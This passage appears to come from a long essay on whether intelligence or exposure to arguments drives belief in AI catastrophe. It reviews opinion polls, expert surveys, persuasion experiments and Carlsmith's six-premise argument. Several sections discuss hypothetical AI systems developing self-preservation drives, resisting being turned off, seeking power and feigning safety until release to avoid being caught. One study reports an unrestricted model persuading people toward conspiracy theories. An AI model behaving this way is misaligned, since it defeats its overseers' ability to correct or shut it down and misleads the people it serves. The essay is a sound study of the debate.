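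Two of the polls surveyed the American public. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* announced the results of one, which YouGov conducted for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates regulation. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, ran the other a few weeks earlier. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, give the figure for Harvard undergraduates and one for the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky.

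| Who answered | When | Number | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | June 2023 | 2,407 | 59% |
| US voters | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | 273 | about 40% |
| Audience at the Harvard talk, beforehand | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |

Harvard selects its students for academic ability, yet they agreed much less often than voters did. This counts against the selection claim, but other differences between the surveys probably explain part of the 30-point gap. The two polls of the public were less than seven weeks apart and differed by 11 points, perhaps because one sampled voters and the other all adults, from different online panels. The students also answered later than the voters, after another year of news about AI. They were also young, and Rethink Priorities found the most disagreement among people aged 18 to 24, although it estimated majority support even in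 that group. Compared with Americans their own age, the Harvard students would probably still look less worried, but by a smaller margin.

The CAIS statement is also about priorities rather than probabilities. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common reason people gave for rejecting it was that other problems were more important. One respondent thought it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war". A student could put the risk of extinction at 5% and still disagree with the statement, while a voter could put it at 0.1% and agree because extinction would be so bad.

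The audience at the talk shows how strongly self-selection can affect a survey result. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, and about half worked outside academia. Most people who go to a talk arguing that AI will kill everyone already take the idea seriously, so the 93% is not evidence that the audience was cleverer than Harvard students.

Elite students in China were not very worried either. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking Universities. Only 17% agreed that AI could pose an extinction-level threat, and 64% disagreed. 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, close to the 78% of Chinese respondents who gave a similar answer in a 2022 Ipsos survey, so the students' optimism on that question may have more to do with their country than their ability. Their answers also depended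 on the question. They ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, but when asked which risk from AI concerned them most, more students ranked existential risk first than any other risk except surveillance.

### A common fear, loosely held

Public worry in the United States has not faded since 2023. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites a YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In September 2026, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of this. The following month, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast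 and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

These totals show that worry is not confined to a clever minority, but they can't show whether it rises with education, because they don't separate graduates from everyone else. Worry has not been a marker of party identity either. In 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told AIPI's pollsters that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and Ortutay and Sanders found that worries about AI still crossed party lines in 2026. Kahan's theory therefore gives little reason to expect skilled partisans to divide over this question.

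The strength of people's belief in AI risk is much harder to measure. When Rethink Priorities asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 15% and the mean 26%, but the most common answer was around 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance. Two months earlier, the same organization had offered phrases instead of percentages, and about 66% had picked "not at all likely". The time frame may explain part of the difference, since Corvino and Li note that the earlier questions covered periods such as the next 10 or 50 years.

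Estimates of extinction from all causes give further reason to doubt these percentages. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans how likely humanity was to die out within about a century for any reason. The median answer was 5% in surveys in 2022 and 2024, and 12% in one group in 2023. Extinction by AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause, so a median of 15% for AI alone suggests that many people were expressing unease rather than reporting a probability they had thought about. About 68% of adults also told Rethink Priorities that in daily life they worried about the negative effects of AI only a little, if at all.

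A defender of the cleverness claim could reply that the public's fear comes from films and headlines, and that clever arguments explain only why some people put the risk at 50% and change careers over it. That reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. "Smart people fall for it" then means that smart people hold a common fear more firmly and act on it more. To test this, we would need to compare the intelligence of the people who changed careers with that of people who heard the same arguments and were not moved by them.

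### What AI researchers think

The best-known survey of experts dates from 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

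So the median researcher gave a third of the probability that the median American gave in the same year. The researchers' question had no deadline and included outcomes short of extinction, which should both have raised their answers. Even allowing for how unreliable the public's numbers are, this is the opposite of what we would expect if technical sophistication made people worry.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might be biased toward alarm. Grace's group replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it had used four wordings, three of which gave a median of 5% and the fourth 10%. That answers the complaint about wording, but not the complaint that worried researchers may be more likely to fill in such a survey.

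Other researchers have asked about worries instead of probabilities. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that existential risk was not the main worry for most of them. This is compatible with Grace's result, because someone who puts the probability of extinction at 5% may still worry most about a harm that is already happening.

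Opinion may have moved since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. People can want to slow AI because of jobs or cyberattacks, so we can't convert this result into a probability of catastrophe, but researchers no longer look much calmer than the public.

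It is also unclear how far to trust researchers as a group. Kestin and Soares point out that knowing the technical difficulties could raise researchers' estimates of the risk, while career choice could lower the group's estimates. People who think that building AI might kill everyone have a good reason not to build it, so those who do will be more skeptical of the risk than others with the same knowledge. Kauk notes that AI specialists' estimates have also differed by roughly a factor of ten from those of superforecasters (people with a proven record on short-term questions).

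### Tools or agents: Field's survey of 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigates the reasons for these disagreements. Severin Field, a fellow at a Cambridge program for AI safety research, emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 111 experts who responded, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from Field's fellowship.

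Field first asked how well they knew four terms from mainstream machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. The argument for AI catastrophe depends on it. Yet 63% of the experts had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. Another 16% knew a little about it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of it. Safety researchers, in turn, were slightly less familiar with mainstream machine learning.

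The experts then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, perhaps because they think the danger deserves attention but some people exaggerate it.

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AIs to spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation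 and control, and favored caution. These clusters are patterns of correlation, and many people must have been near the middle, since the average answer on whether future AIs will be mere tools was 3.06, with a standard deviation of about 1.

The averages for each profession show more precisely where people disagreed:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
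| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The professions nearly agreed that such drives will emerge, but differed much more about the off switch. This suggests that they disagree mainly about whether people could control an AI with such drives, and less about whether it would have them. People in industry have the most obvious financial reason to play down the danger, but they were only a little more dismissive than academics, and slightly less confident about the off switch. The groups are tiny, though. All nine averages that Field gives for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

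Field also gave each person one of four short texts. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; and Bill Joy, a computer scientist. The fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. Some who commented on their text complained that it was dramatic but lacked evidence, or that it naively extrapolated from past trends. Worry rose slightly afterwards, but the rise could have been due to chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

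### Does knowledge produce worry, or worry study?

Among the 111 experts in Field's survey, those more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was weak, at -0.23, where 0 would mean no relationship and -1 a perfect inverse one. Familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion (0.23 squared), and the margin of error on the correlation runs from roughly -0.05 to -0.40.

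Field suggests that much skepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature rather than from rejecting its premises. If so, learning about AI safety makes people more worried. For example, people who think an AI can always be turned off may not have considered why it might resist, and would change their minds if they did. Some of Field's other results fit this explanation. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it.

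On the other reading, worry leads people to study. Few researchers read deeply about a danger they consider imaginary, so those who know the vocabulary will mostly be believers whether or not the arguments are any good. Trammell's filter has the same effect. People who can explain the astrological houses are more likely than others to believe in astrology, just as people who can explain how epidemics grow are more likely to take epidemics seriously. We would expect both correlations, but only the one about epidemics is a reason to agree with the people who know the terms.

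A few people could also account for most of the correlation. Suppose the seven safety researchers averaged 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, everyone else averaged 1.2, and familiarity was unrelated to worry within each group. The gap between the groups would still give a correlation of about -0.19 across the whole sample. Since Field recruited most of those seven through an AI safety fellowship, the result may show little more than that people who work on AI safety know its vocabulary and worry about AI.

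Evidence from elsewhere is inconclusive. Before the Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between how much people had heard about the arguments and how high they rated the risk. But everyone there had chosen to come, and those new to the arguments were probably more worried than most people who hadn't heard them. In China, Corvino and Li found that Tsinghua students reported more familiarity with AI than Peking students but were less inclined to believe that it would ever surpass human intelligence. Knowing about AI and knowing the arguments for catastrophe may therefore move people's beliefs in different directions.

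Both readings predict the correlation that Field found, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it gives little support to either the worried or the skeptics. Critics can't use a small gap in machine learning vocabulary to dismiss the worried as people who don't understand the technology. Nor can the worried assume that skeptics would change their minds if they did the reading.

### The missing study

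No published study appears to have measured reasoning ability and belief in AI catastrophe in the same people. This is surprising, since critics and believers often mention the intelligence of the people involved, and such a study would be cheap to run.

An experiment by Coleman and colleagues comes closest to testing whether reasoning ability affects worry about extinction. They gave some of their 568 American participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was 5% among those who had the training and 12% among those who had not. We might have expected the training to raise estimates, because people who write about extinction risk often use this method. But the question covered extinction from any cause, not just AI, and the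 experiment tested the effect of a short lesson rather than of ability. The lesson also used an unlikely volcanic eruption as an example, which may simply have led participants to think of small numbers.

Kauk put Grace's question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its best estimate, though it raised the upper end of its range. The models learned from human writing, including published surveys on this question, and their developers shaped how they answer, so these results are not evidence that intelligence leads to worry.

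Psychologists already have the tests they would need to study whether clever reasoning explains belief in AI risk. Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, showed that a test of whether people stop to check a tempting wrong answer predicts a wide range of beliefs better than ordinary math tests do. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) used a version of that test to study belief that AI can predict a person's own behavior, not belief in AI risk. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* found that numeracy, general intelligence and cognitive reflection were all related to how people judged risks and benefits, though not those of AI.

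A good study would give these tests to a large, representative sample and ask the same people about AI catastrophe. It would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.1. It should also include a separate sample of AI researchers, because the general sample would contain few of them. The survey should cover what people have read, where they work and whether their friends are worried. It should also include a question about a danger with a known probability, such as a large asteroid impact, because people who are bad with percentages often say 50% when they mean "I don't know". Without that comparison, skilled reasoners might look less worried about AI only because they use small numbers correctly.

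The results would show whether estimates rise with ability, even among people who have read the same things, or only spread further apart, as Kahan's theory predicts. To learn whether knowledge produces worry, researchers would have to survey the same people more than once. They could, for instance, survey first-year doctoral students in machine learning before and after a required course on AI safety. The course should be required so that students who would not have chosen it also hear the arguments.

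## What happens when people hear the arguments? Two persuasion experiments

When researchers have presented people with the arguments about AI and measured the result, the effects have been much smaller than in Cegłowski's story, where an hour with the people in funny robes leaves you utterly persuaded. Long essays raised blog readers' concern by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and most of the audience at an hour-long Harvard event did not change their estimates. The arguments do influence some people, especially newcomers, but we can't tell from either experiment whether that is because the arguments are sound.

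### Four essays and a placebo

In September 2016, a month before Cegłowski's talk, Scott Alexander was writing an essay on AI risk and wanted to know whether somebody had already written a better one, and whether persuasive essays work at all. He posted a call for volunteers, *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), on his old blog, Slate Star Codex. It especially invited people who thought AI risk was stupid. More than 3,000 people took part.

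Alexander assigned each person an essay by the last digit of their birth date. Since that digit has nothing to do with opinions about AI, the groups should have been alike before they read anything. Four groups each read a different essay arguing that AI is dangerous: an introduction from the blog Wait But Why, a draft of Alexander's own list of questions and answers, a piece by Lyle Cantor, and a piece by Michael Cohen. The fifth group read a placebo, an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written their essay. Seventy percent said they finished it.

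The main question in Alexander's (2016) *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, which he had chosen in advance, was "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?" The average answer rose by 0.5 points. Readers of the four AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo, but the four essay groups did not differ significantly from one another.

He also asked about separate steps of the argument, again on a scale from 1 to 10:

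| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| we will invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

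The two claims readers doubted most were that human-level AI would arrive this century and that it would then become superintelligent within a year. Alexander pointed out that the argument does not strictly need either claim, because later or slower development could also end badly.

The essays stressed different premises, so readers who weighed each premise separately should have changed their answers most on the ones their essay argued for. Alexander found little sign of this. He suggested that people who became more worried in general may have raised all their answers together, though the data were too noisy to be sure. The quality of the writing didn't make a clear difference either. Several commenters found Cantor's essay dull, and one called it "absolutely terribly written". Cantor replied that it was about a fifth as long as the others and had done only slightly worse. If readers had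 been persuaded by impressive writing, we might have expected a bigger gap.

About 38% of participants were only a little familiar with AI risk. Their concern rose by 0.8 points, which implies a rise of about 0.3 among everyone else, but the difference between the two groups was not significant. A month later, about two-thirds of the overall effect remained, and all four essay groups were still significantly more concerned than the placebo group. By then the sample had shrunk from 3,627 to 2,347.

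### An evening at Harvard

The second experiment had fewer participants and no control group, but it included a live discussion. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. He asked, for instance, whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

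Kestin and Soares, who ran the survey and wrote the study, had both been on stage, one of them as the advocate. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching anonymous surveys before and after. The main question repeated the one Grace's group had asked AI researchers about extinction or disempowerment, but added the assumption that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. People answered by choosing one of seven bands.

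The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the bands are so wide that a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by 20 points. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each band, rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same band.

How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.)

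| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The experts' 20% represents two people and could easily be due to chance (P = 0.25). Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have better appreciated the counterarguments. Experts also barely changed one another's views in a much longer structured debate.

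People also became more confident, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale overall and by 0.8 among those with little familiarity. Those who raised their estimates tended to gain confidence too, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of genuine belief updating. But people swayed by a good speaker would also become more confident, so this result hardly favors one explanation over the other.

They also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. It compares the best-fitting hypothesis, that 29 of every 35 people who change their answer will raise it, with the hypothesis that raising and lowering are equally likely. This is strong evidence that answers shifted upward. But the ratio doesn't compare sound reasoning with rationalization as explanations for the shift, and a skilled charlatan could have produced the same figure.

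### Why people moved

One explanation is that people were hearing good arguments for the first time. The Harvard results fit this fairly well, because the people who had heard least changed their views most, and a sensible person should respond to new arguments rather than repeated ones. But in Alexander's experiment, readers who already knew the subject also became a little more concerned. Many of them can't have learned much from an introductory essay, so something other than new information may have influenced them.

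Participants may have given higher numbers out of politeness. One of Alexander's commenters pointed out that participants could tell whether they had been given an AI essay, and wondered if the result would replicate for someone "less beloved". Alexander had asked only half the participants for their opinions beforehand, so that the rest would have no earlier number to raise, and both halves gave similar answers afterwards. But people who hadn't stated an opinion beforehand could still have agreed with him out of politeness. The effect that remained after a month is better evidence against politeness, though Alexander, a popular blogger, was still asking the questions. At Harvard, people answered minutes after listening to Soares, and nobody checked a month later. That survey was anonymous, which would have reduced social pressure but not removed it.

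Both audiences were also well disposed to the topic. This cannot explain the difference between Alexander's essays and his placebo, because all five groups were made up of blog readers, but it limits what we can conclude about other people. The problem is worse at Harvard, where the typical attendee arrived thinking the risk was around 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. Newcomers began at about the same level as everyone else but finished higher than people who had known the arguments for years, perhaps because the effect of hearing an argument for the first time fades.

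Hearing only one side may matter most. In 2024, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* described an informal poll of about 570 Americans in four rounds. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one short argument, and estimated again. In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. In the main round, without the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

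The first round was tiny, and the skeptics had the last word, so it doesn't show that the counterarguments were better. It does suggest that what organizers include can affect which way people move. A debate in June 2023 is a similar reason for caution. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued before a live audience that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Agreement with the claim fell from 67% to 64%, which Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records as a win for the skeptics. At Harvard, Kestin raised objections, but Soares answered them, and no skeptic was there to reply.

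AI Impacts also included a dummy argument. It had the same introduction as the others, which presented it as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, though it ranked third from last at raising estimates of the danger. It may be a good argument about music, but ratings of how compelling an argument is are evidently a poor guide to whether it supports its conclusion.

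Even headlines can change how people rate the danger from AI. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not style. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. That is 6 or 7% of the scale's range, about the same proportion as the half-point increase from Alexander's long essays on a ten-point scale.

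The two studies asked different people different questions, and on a ten-point scale the effect of the headlines was weaker and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. But if a few alarming headlines can raise concern roughly as much as thousands of words of reasoning, a small rise in concern is not good evidence that people followed the reasoning.

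All this counts against the most dramatic version of the persuasion claim. Alexander's readers were much like the people Cegłowski worried about, and the commenters included a mathematician and a machine learning researcher. They read some of the best-known popular cases for AI risk, and on average they moved half a point. Some readers jumped by three points or more, however, so the average may hide a few dramatic conversions. People who devote their careers to AI risk have also usually heard the arguments many times, often from friends.

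### False conclusions persuade too

To test whether arguments persuade people more when their conclusions are true, we need arguments for conclusions already known to be true or false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a test in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned each to chat with an AI that argued either for or against it. A fact-check of the theories in the first three studies rated 91% of them false.

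In the first study, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. When it argued against a conspiracy theory, belief fell by 12.1 points out of 100, and when it argued in favor, belief rose by 13.6 points. The sizes of these changes did not differ significantly. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger than those against it, at 4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects. So in these conversations, being persuaded was almost no evidence that the conclusion was true.

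Two other measurements better distinguished arguments for true conclusions from arguments for false ones. The first was the share of people who moved by at least 40 points, which was 16% among those who talked to the AI that argued against the conspiracy and 7% among those who heard the case for it. A shift that large was therefore about 2.3 times as likely when the AI argued for the conclusion that was nearly always true. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, but found the pattern again in their fourth study. The second measurement was whether the new belief survived correction. After a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims, people who had been talked into a conspiracy theory believed it less than they had at the start, whereas people who had been talked out of one mostly stayed that way after the same kind of conversation.

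Costello and colleagues also tried telling the AI to use only accurate claims. Its case against conspiracies remained about as persuasive, shifting belief by 11 points, while the effect of its case for them fell to 4.6 points. So requiring accuracy favors the truth, though accurate but carefully selected facts can still mislead people. The advantage may be smaller in the dispute about AI catastrophe, because a fact-checker can look up what happened on September 11 but not what a superintelligent system will want.

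More educated participants were slightly harder to persuade (P = 0.042). The effect is small, and education is not the same as intelligence, but it points against the idea that clever arguments easily persuade clever people.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the humans had chosen the topic and researched it in advance. The AI's advantage came largely from producing more information faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length. So an outsider who loses an argument about AI risk to someone who has studied it for ten years, whether a believer or a skeptic, may have lost because the other person knew more facts.

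### A better experiment

None of these studies compares sound and unsound arguments on both sides of the debate about AI catastrophe. Researchers could do this with four texts: a sound case for worry, a sound case for skepticism, and a deliberately flawed version of each. Committed advocates should write the sound versions, since opponents of a position rarely make the best case for it. One editor should then give all four the same length and style, and independent readers should check that they seem equally polished.

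Both camps would have to recognize the flaws. The flawed case for worry could be that every advanced AI will try to seize the world's resources, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. But an AI won't necessarily do everything that would be useful to it. The flawed case for skepticism could be that the risk from AI must be close to zero, because humanity has survived every past prediction of its extinction. But if one of those predictions had come true, nobody would be around to record it.

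Researchers would then randomly assign a representative sample to read one of the four texts or, in a fifth group, something irrelevant. This would avoid the problem of self-selected audiences. It would also get around Trammell's filter if people who lose patience with the argument still answer the final questions. Participants would first take tests of numeracy and cognitive reflection, then estimate the probability of AI catastrophe before reading, immediately afterwards and a month later. A worried and a skeptical researcher should run the study together, so that participants are less inclined to give the answers they think one side wants.

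The useful measurement is how much further people move after a sound text than after its flawed twin. Suppose the results looked like this, in percentage points (the numbers are invented):

| | Sound version | Flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| Case for worry | +8 | +7 |
| Case for skepticism | −6 | −2 |

These readers can tell good skeptical arguments from bad ones, but a bad argument for worry persuades them nearly as much as a good one. If the most skilled reasoners showed this pattern more strongly than everyone else, the cleverness claim would have its first direct support. If they were instead persuaded much more by the good arguments than the bad ones on both sides, their opinions about AI would deserve extra weight. If worried and skeptical readers each caught only the other side's mistake, that would look like motivated reasoning, although prior beliefs could also make people check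 unwelcome arguments more carefully.

After the second estimate, researchers could also explain the flaw to those who had read a flawed version and see whether they moved back, as most of Costello's participants did. Another group could read both sound texts in random order, each followed by a reply from the other side, with each camp having the last word equally often. How the skilled readers in this group changed their estimates would be better evidence about the merits of the arguments than any of the one-sided results.

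The experiment would have to be large. If people's changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, it would need about 800 readers per side for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the sound and flawed versions. Detecting an equally large difference between more and less skilled readers would take four times as many, or about 6,300 for the two sides together, which is still fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

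A harder problem is that worried and skeptical people disagree about which arguments are flawed. They could probably agree that the two mistakes above are mistakes, but not on whether it is a mistake to infer that later language models will be safe because today's are friendly. The experiment could therefore test who notices the errors that both sides recognize, but we would have to assume that the same people are also better judges of the disputed steps.

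## A six-step argument examined: Carlsmith on power-seeking AI

Some critics distrust any conclusion that depends on a long chain of abstract reasoning. Each step may look plausible even when the conclusion is very unlikely, and a clever person can always add another step. People worried about AI risk and skeptics do seem to differ here, since the worried group gave multi-step arguments more weight in an eight-week structured debate.

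The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote down one such chain so that other people could check it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he divided the case for AI catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about 5%. Reviewers of the same argument gave estimates from one in five million to 77%. Many of them, including some of the most skeptical, thought people would probably be able to build dangerous systems. They disagreed much more about whether people could keep such systems under control.

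### The six premises

Carlsmith considers only one route to catastrophe, in which, by 2070, AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and people permanently lose control of them. The systems he has in mind can outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They can also make plans, carry them out, and understand how having power over people would affect those plans.

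Each premise assumes that all the earlier ones are true:

1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to release (40%).
4. Some released systems will seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
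5. The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. This loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be (95%).

The product is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%

Carlsmith was least sure how to think about the third premise. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and training it strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. Carlsmith thought a system could pretend to be safe until its release, but pointed out that only some systems would have a reason to, and that developers would be looking out for it.

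On the fifth premise, he noted that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and falls far short of ending human control. After damage on that scale, governments might ban some systems and companies might recall others. These responses could fail if AI improved very quickly, or if the systems behaved well for years after release to avoid getting caught too early.

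### How far the total moves

Lowering the probability of every premise by ten percentage points reduces the total to 1.6%. Raising each by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, increases it to 12.7%. Few people could say whether they believe premise 4 at 55%, 65% or 75%, yet differences that small across all six premises change the answer by a factor of eight. When Carlsmith put in his own low and high estimates, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

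By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%, and he explains why in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). His earlier total of 5% included a 65% chance that the systems would exist, which implied a 92% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe if they did. He then imagined facing machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, and realized he expected to be "more than 8% scared".

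Greater confidence that such systems are coming can't explain this revision by itself. Even with the first two premises at 100% and the other four unchanged, the total is only 9.9%. So Carlsmith must have become more pessimistic about a later step, or given more weight to routes outside the six premises. The note he added to the report gives only the new total, so readers can't see what changed.

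A critic could say that Carlsmith changed his conclusion because of a feeling. He considers a similar objection himself. People with a phobia of flying know that they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but that is no reason to think so now. He calls it "a judgment call" and trusts his future self more because he will have seen more evidence by then. It is reasonable to check premises against what they imply, because if you don't believe the implication, you have made a mistake somewhere. But someone adjusting the premises to suit a fear would do the same thing.

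Carlsmith also judges the revision by a rule of probability. If you think something is 5% likely, you should think there is at most a 50% chance that you will ever reasonably put it at 10%. His estimate more than doubled within about a year. He says new evidence might explain this, but that he may simply have been wrong before. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology of companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future.

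### How others priced the premises

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that employed Carlsmith when he wrote the report, asked outsiders to review it. Twelve reviewers made their probabilities public, and the median of their overall probabilities was about 3%. Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters assess the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2023) gives the superforecasters' medians from May 2023. The table compares these medians with the estimates of two reviewers from opposite ends of the range, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad.

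| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| 6. A catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

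Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that the systems would be possible, but his overall probability was more than 200,000 times lower. Nearly all of the difference comes from premises 3 and 5. He wanted a positive argument that AI systems would tend to seek power, and he doubted that people would lose control permanently.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose later warning about AI was one of the texts in Field's survey, put the total at 0.5%. He thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily unless AI improved explosively or many systems worked together to deceive people. He also gave only a 50% chance that losing power to AI would be a catastrophe, because the systems' values might be close to ours or even better.

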